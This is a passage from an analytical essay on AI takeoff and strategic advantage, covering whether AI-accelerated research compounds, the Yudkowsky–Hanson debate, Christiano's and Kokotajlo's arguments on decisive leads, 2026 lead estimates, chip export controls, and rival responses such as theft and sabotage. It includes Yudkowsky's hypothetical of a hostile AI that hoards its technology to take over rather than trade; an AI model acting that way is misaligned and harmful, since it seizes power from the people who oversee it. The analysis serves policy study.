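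To find out whether gains like these could sustain themselves, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. The feedback would therefore sustain itself only if each 4.5-point gain doubled research effort, or raised it by about 15% per point.

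Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if research productivity has really risen 4-fold since then, that is only about 9% per point. At that rate, one doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. AI would then more than double the effect of every other improvement, but progress would still slow without more people and more chips.

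The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. They assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times a year for all the methods used to build a model. The table repeats the calculation with both figures and with two values for AI's effect on research. It shows how many further doublings each doubling leads to. The feedback sustains itself if that number is above 1.

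| Productivity gain since February 2025 | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates passes the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold gain is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating on its own. But they believe the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

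Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system would fit Good's description of a machine that designs better machines, but each successor could still be a smaller improvement than the one before.

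The feedback also requires only one narrow ability, improving algorithms. Companies can check quickly whether a program runs faster or scores higher on a test, so AI may learn this kind of work sooner than work whose results take months to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then improve rapidly at mathematics and writing software but much more slowly at planning a military campaign.

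## Whether one actor could keep and compound a lead

A singularity would make one actor dominant only if that actor started ahead and could use its lead to get further ahead before the others caught up.

### Why no computing lead has compounded

In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that no group or country had ever reinvested a lead in computing until it could take over the world. People have used computers to build better computers since the 1950s, so one might have expected a country with an early lead to pull steadily away from the rest.

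His explanation was that no one controls the whole chain of production. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, wanted to build software tools that would help his team build still better tools. But he had to buy his chips from Intel and his electricity from a power company, and couldn't improve either himself.

Suppose that each improvement in computing leads to 1.2 further improvements across the whole economy, which is enough for progress to sustain itself. If only half of those happen inside one company, each of its improvements leads to 0.6 more there, then 0.36, and so on. The total, including the original improvement, never exceeds 2.5. Industry-wide progress can therefore accelerate while the company's private gains shrink toward zero.

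Yudkowsky thought that races would become less stable if one group could do all the production and research itself. His example was molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. A nanotechnology factory might gather its own energy and raw materials and copy itself. He then imagined emulated human brains doing the research while running ten thousand times faster than real ones. A group that found an improvement 50 minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of working time to build on it.

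Yudkowsky didn't expect events to go this way, and he saw reasons why even a nanotechnology race might stay close. Factories would probably become able to make half of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, with other countries only slightly behind at each stage. A country that could copy its factories would still have to design weapons for them to make. Ordinary computers give their owner much less independence than such factories would. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have used a modern computer sent back to 1950 to take over the world, because our computing industry relies on a chain of chip factories.

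Codebreaking certainly gave the Allies a large advantage, but that advantage didn't compound. Britain kept its Colossus codebreaking computer secret to protect its methods, which also made it harder for British industry to build on the machine. One reader objected that Colossus had given Britain a supreme advantage by making the German navy almost useless, but the U-boats used Enigma, which Colossus didn't break.

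### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson replied with an argument he had first made nine years earlier, in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999). He wrote that the worldwide division of labour had made people rich and that they would not soon give it up. He thought futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient space colonies, factories and AI projects because people evolved in small tribes that made most of what they needed. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

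Hanson also doubted that better technology would bring production into one place. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials grows roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows with its surface area. Machinery for eight times the output therefore costs only about four times as much, or half as much per unit. Yudkowsky answered that computing had gone the other way. Sending data costs almost nothing, yet most computers do their own calculations on general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialists.

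Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI projects would share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected their designs to differ so much that one system could hardly use another's knowledge. Hanson expected them to settle on common standards, as most industries do, and thought that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. So far, Hanson has been closer to the truth, since most leading language models use variants of the same architecture and developers can train one model on another's answers.

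In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that the belief in a winner-take-all race can bring one about. If each side thinks the other will use a new technology to seize everything, neither will share it. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with nanotechnology, where he thought a project could pull ahead if others stopped trading with it. But he expected AI to have "upward cliffs", single discoveries that would let whoever made them take over even if everyone had shared everything until then. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument that AI differed so much from every earlier technology.

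### What would count as decisive

Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. In the reading group on Bostrom's book led by Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion, so losing a few cities would probably not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States had dominated the world this way, a small group within the bomb project could hardly have done so.

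A small group would need very large productivity gains to become dominant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of $1 billion a year. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. A project with a budget of $100 billion a year would reach the same sizes with 10-fold and 100-fold rises. Christiano also thought that governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it overtake them.

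He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might own 90% of what mattered. The essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) similarly predicts that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate whoever doesn't, and compares this to the start of the atomic age. But the American monopoly on the bomb didn't bring complete domination, and a rival that can now retaliate with nuclear weapons is harder to dominate than the Soviet Union was in 1946.

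### Whether a gradual takeoff could be enough

In a debate that began in 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued that one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He thought that during the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest could have taken over the world. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had an Elo rating about 400 points above that of the entire world in 1910, or ten-to-one odds in its favor. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as 30 years were then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company with patient investors might keep its discoveries secret for long enough.

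One reader doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel for its tanks. The same reader pointed out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Afghanistan and still failed politically. Another objected that the figure of 30 years came from large countries. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources has to double in size about 17 times to match the world, so it would need a much longer lead.

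Christiano thought secrecy would be too expensive. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on further research, while one that keeps it secret depends on investors. If the sellers' income doubles every six months, a fund that matches their research budget at the start will equal only a sixteenth of that budget after two years. Kokotajlo answered that a government could keep up by taxing the growing economy. A company can also sell access to an AI system without revealing how it works, as most leading AI companies now do.

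Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had assumed that a company could keep a lead of fixed length in time while progress sped up. But a company's lead consists of the ideas it has and its rivals don't. If it is D ideas ahead and a rival gains v ideas a year, the lead in time is

L = D / v

Suppose two companies each gain 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from their own, and the leader is 100 ideas ahead, which is a one-year lead. If all research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, so a 100-idea lead shrinks to about five weeks, and a one-year lead now means being 1,000 ideas ahead. Even if the leader then makes 200 discoveries of its own each year to the follower's 100, and keeps them all secret, it needs nine years to regain a one-year lead.

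Kokotajlo argued that the lead needed for domination also shrinks as progress speeds up. In this example, the actual lead and the lead needed both shrink tenfold, so the leader is no closer to domination than before. He thought that keeping a three-year lead through a rapid takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

The original argument works better if every company relies on its own research. The leader and the follower are then like two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Public research helps both companies equally, so a great deal depends on how much of the progress happens in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting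 several years would probably have enough. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

### How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

The best-measured lead in AI is the lead of closed models, which only their developers can run, over open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

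The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI estimated it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's estimate of four to seven months, from July 2026, covers only cyber tasks. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and on private tests the gap has been almost twice as large. None of these comparisons includes models that companies use internally before release, so the true lead could be longer.

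Even a follower that is months behind the leader can do much of the same work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and other tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth.

Four months is close to the low end of Kokotajlo's range, which is 0.3 years (about three and a half months). But that figure is for a world where progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. At today's pace, a four-month lead is worth much less.

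The gap in compute between the United States and China is larger. In Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' data on AI supercomputers up to early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%, a ratio of 5. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true ratio could be quite different. If compute in both countries doubled every nine months, as it did in the leading machines, a ratio of 5 would put China about 21 months behind.

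| What is compared | Date | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Closed and open-weight models, furniture test | 2026 | About 7 months |
| Closed and open-weight models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| American and Chinese AI supercomputers | Early 2025 | 5 times the compute, or about 21 months |

Chinese developers make most of the best open models, so China seems to be much closer to the United States in models than in compute. One reason is that American compute is split among several companies, and a Chinese developer has to match only the best of them. Followers can also learn from published research and from the leader's models. But a country with five times the compute can still run five times as many copies of an equally good model, which would matter a great deal if those copies did research. So a small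 gap in models doesn't show that the gap in compute is harmless to the follower.

### Chips and export controls

Neither the United States nor China controls the whole chain that produces AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and much of their specialised memory comes from South Korea. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this dependence makes it hard for any one country to compound a lead in hardware. It also gives the United States and its allies a way to hold China back, because China can't easily replace suppliers with few or no competitors.

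In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the ban, and a year later the US government banned several of those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 15% as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, so it is poor for training models. Its memory is faster than the H100's, though, which makes it quite good for running them. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and announced in December that it would let China buy the much stronger H200.

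Decisions about which chips a company may buy can change the compute ratio between rivals faster than Moore's Law can. Suppose an American and a Chinese company buy the same number of chips. If the American company buys Nvidia's GB300 and the Chinese company can get only the H20, the American company has about 17 times the peak compute. If the Chinese company can buy the H200, the ratio drops to about 2.5. At the pace of Moore's Law, a company would need more than five years to raise its lead from 2.5 times to 17 times, even if its rival made no progress.

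The effect of the US export controls on chips is hard to measure. American companies greatly increased their spending in the same years, so they would have pulled ahead somewhat even without the controls. Some Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought others into China. The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which could make the controls less effective later.

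The controls will keep widening the ratio only if they stop China's chips from improving instead of just delaying the improvement. That would take both a ban on chip imports and equipment controls that keep Chinese factories from advancing.

### What rivals can do

A follower's easiest response is to copy the leader through distillation, in which a developer asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can save much of the trial and error behind the original, but it works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models. If faster progress makes those models more valuable for the leader's own research, the leader may stop selling access, and rivals would have nothing recent to copy.

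Buying access has the same weakness. A company that rents a leader's model gets most of the model's benefits without building one. Yudkowsky thought this arrangement would end if taking over became possible. In his example, a hostile AI gets a payoff of 10 from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over, so it doesn't trade. A company run by people has more to lose from a failed attempt, and governments can punish it, but the temptation to hoard also grows with the potential gain.

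A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up in models at once, though it would still have less compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies.

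Faster progress makes theft less useful in some ways. Recruiting a spy inside a company takes about as long as before, but a stolen model goes out of date sooner. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans. A thief may also need months to learn to use stolen code as well as its authors do. But if the leader makes ten times as many discoveries in a year, a single theft yields ten times as many.

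Followers could also form an alliance. Four rivals that each have a quarter of the leader's compute would together match it. Kokotajlo doubted that alliances would stop a leader, because someone in an alliance with many members will probably leak its discoveries to the leader, while a single company can keep secrets more easily. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could unite against the strongest but usually don't. Christiano replied that the world economy already works as a kind of alliance, because companies that trade use one another's technology without negotiating a treaty. Faster progress weakens formal alliances most, since governments may need years to agree on how to share chips and research.

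Rivals can instead agree to limit the race. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors, proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, as he explained to Lawfare. Each could then see that the other was not racing ahead in secret. The faster AI improves, the more often they would have to check. A month of secret work raises capability by about 12% if AI capability doubles every six months, but by 100% if it doubles every month. Limits on hardware may be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms, because large data centres are difficult to hide.

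The most dangerous response to a lead is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a country tried to dominate the world through AI, it would provoke its rivals to disable its projects. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought the threat could discourage any country from trying.

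Critics doubt the analogy. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but an important new algorithm may leave no sign outside the company that found it. The two sides might also disagree about how much progress justifies an attack. Sabotage may only delay a project if its owner has copies of the model in several places, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

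A lead in AI doesn't by itself make data centres harder to bomb, so the threat of physical attack weakens less than alliances or theft do. But faster progress gives rivals less time to find out what the leader has achieved and decide what to do. A government that expects only a few weeks' warning may attack before it has good evidence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, the journalist Robert Wright cites the sabotage argument as a reason not to race. The host, Nathan Labenz, gives the best case he can for racing, which is that the leader might need to be perhaps three to six months ahead in 2028 or 2029 to make its most powerful systems safe. Wright isn't convinced, because racing to gain those months could provoke the attack.
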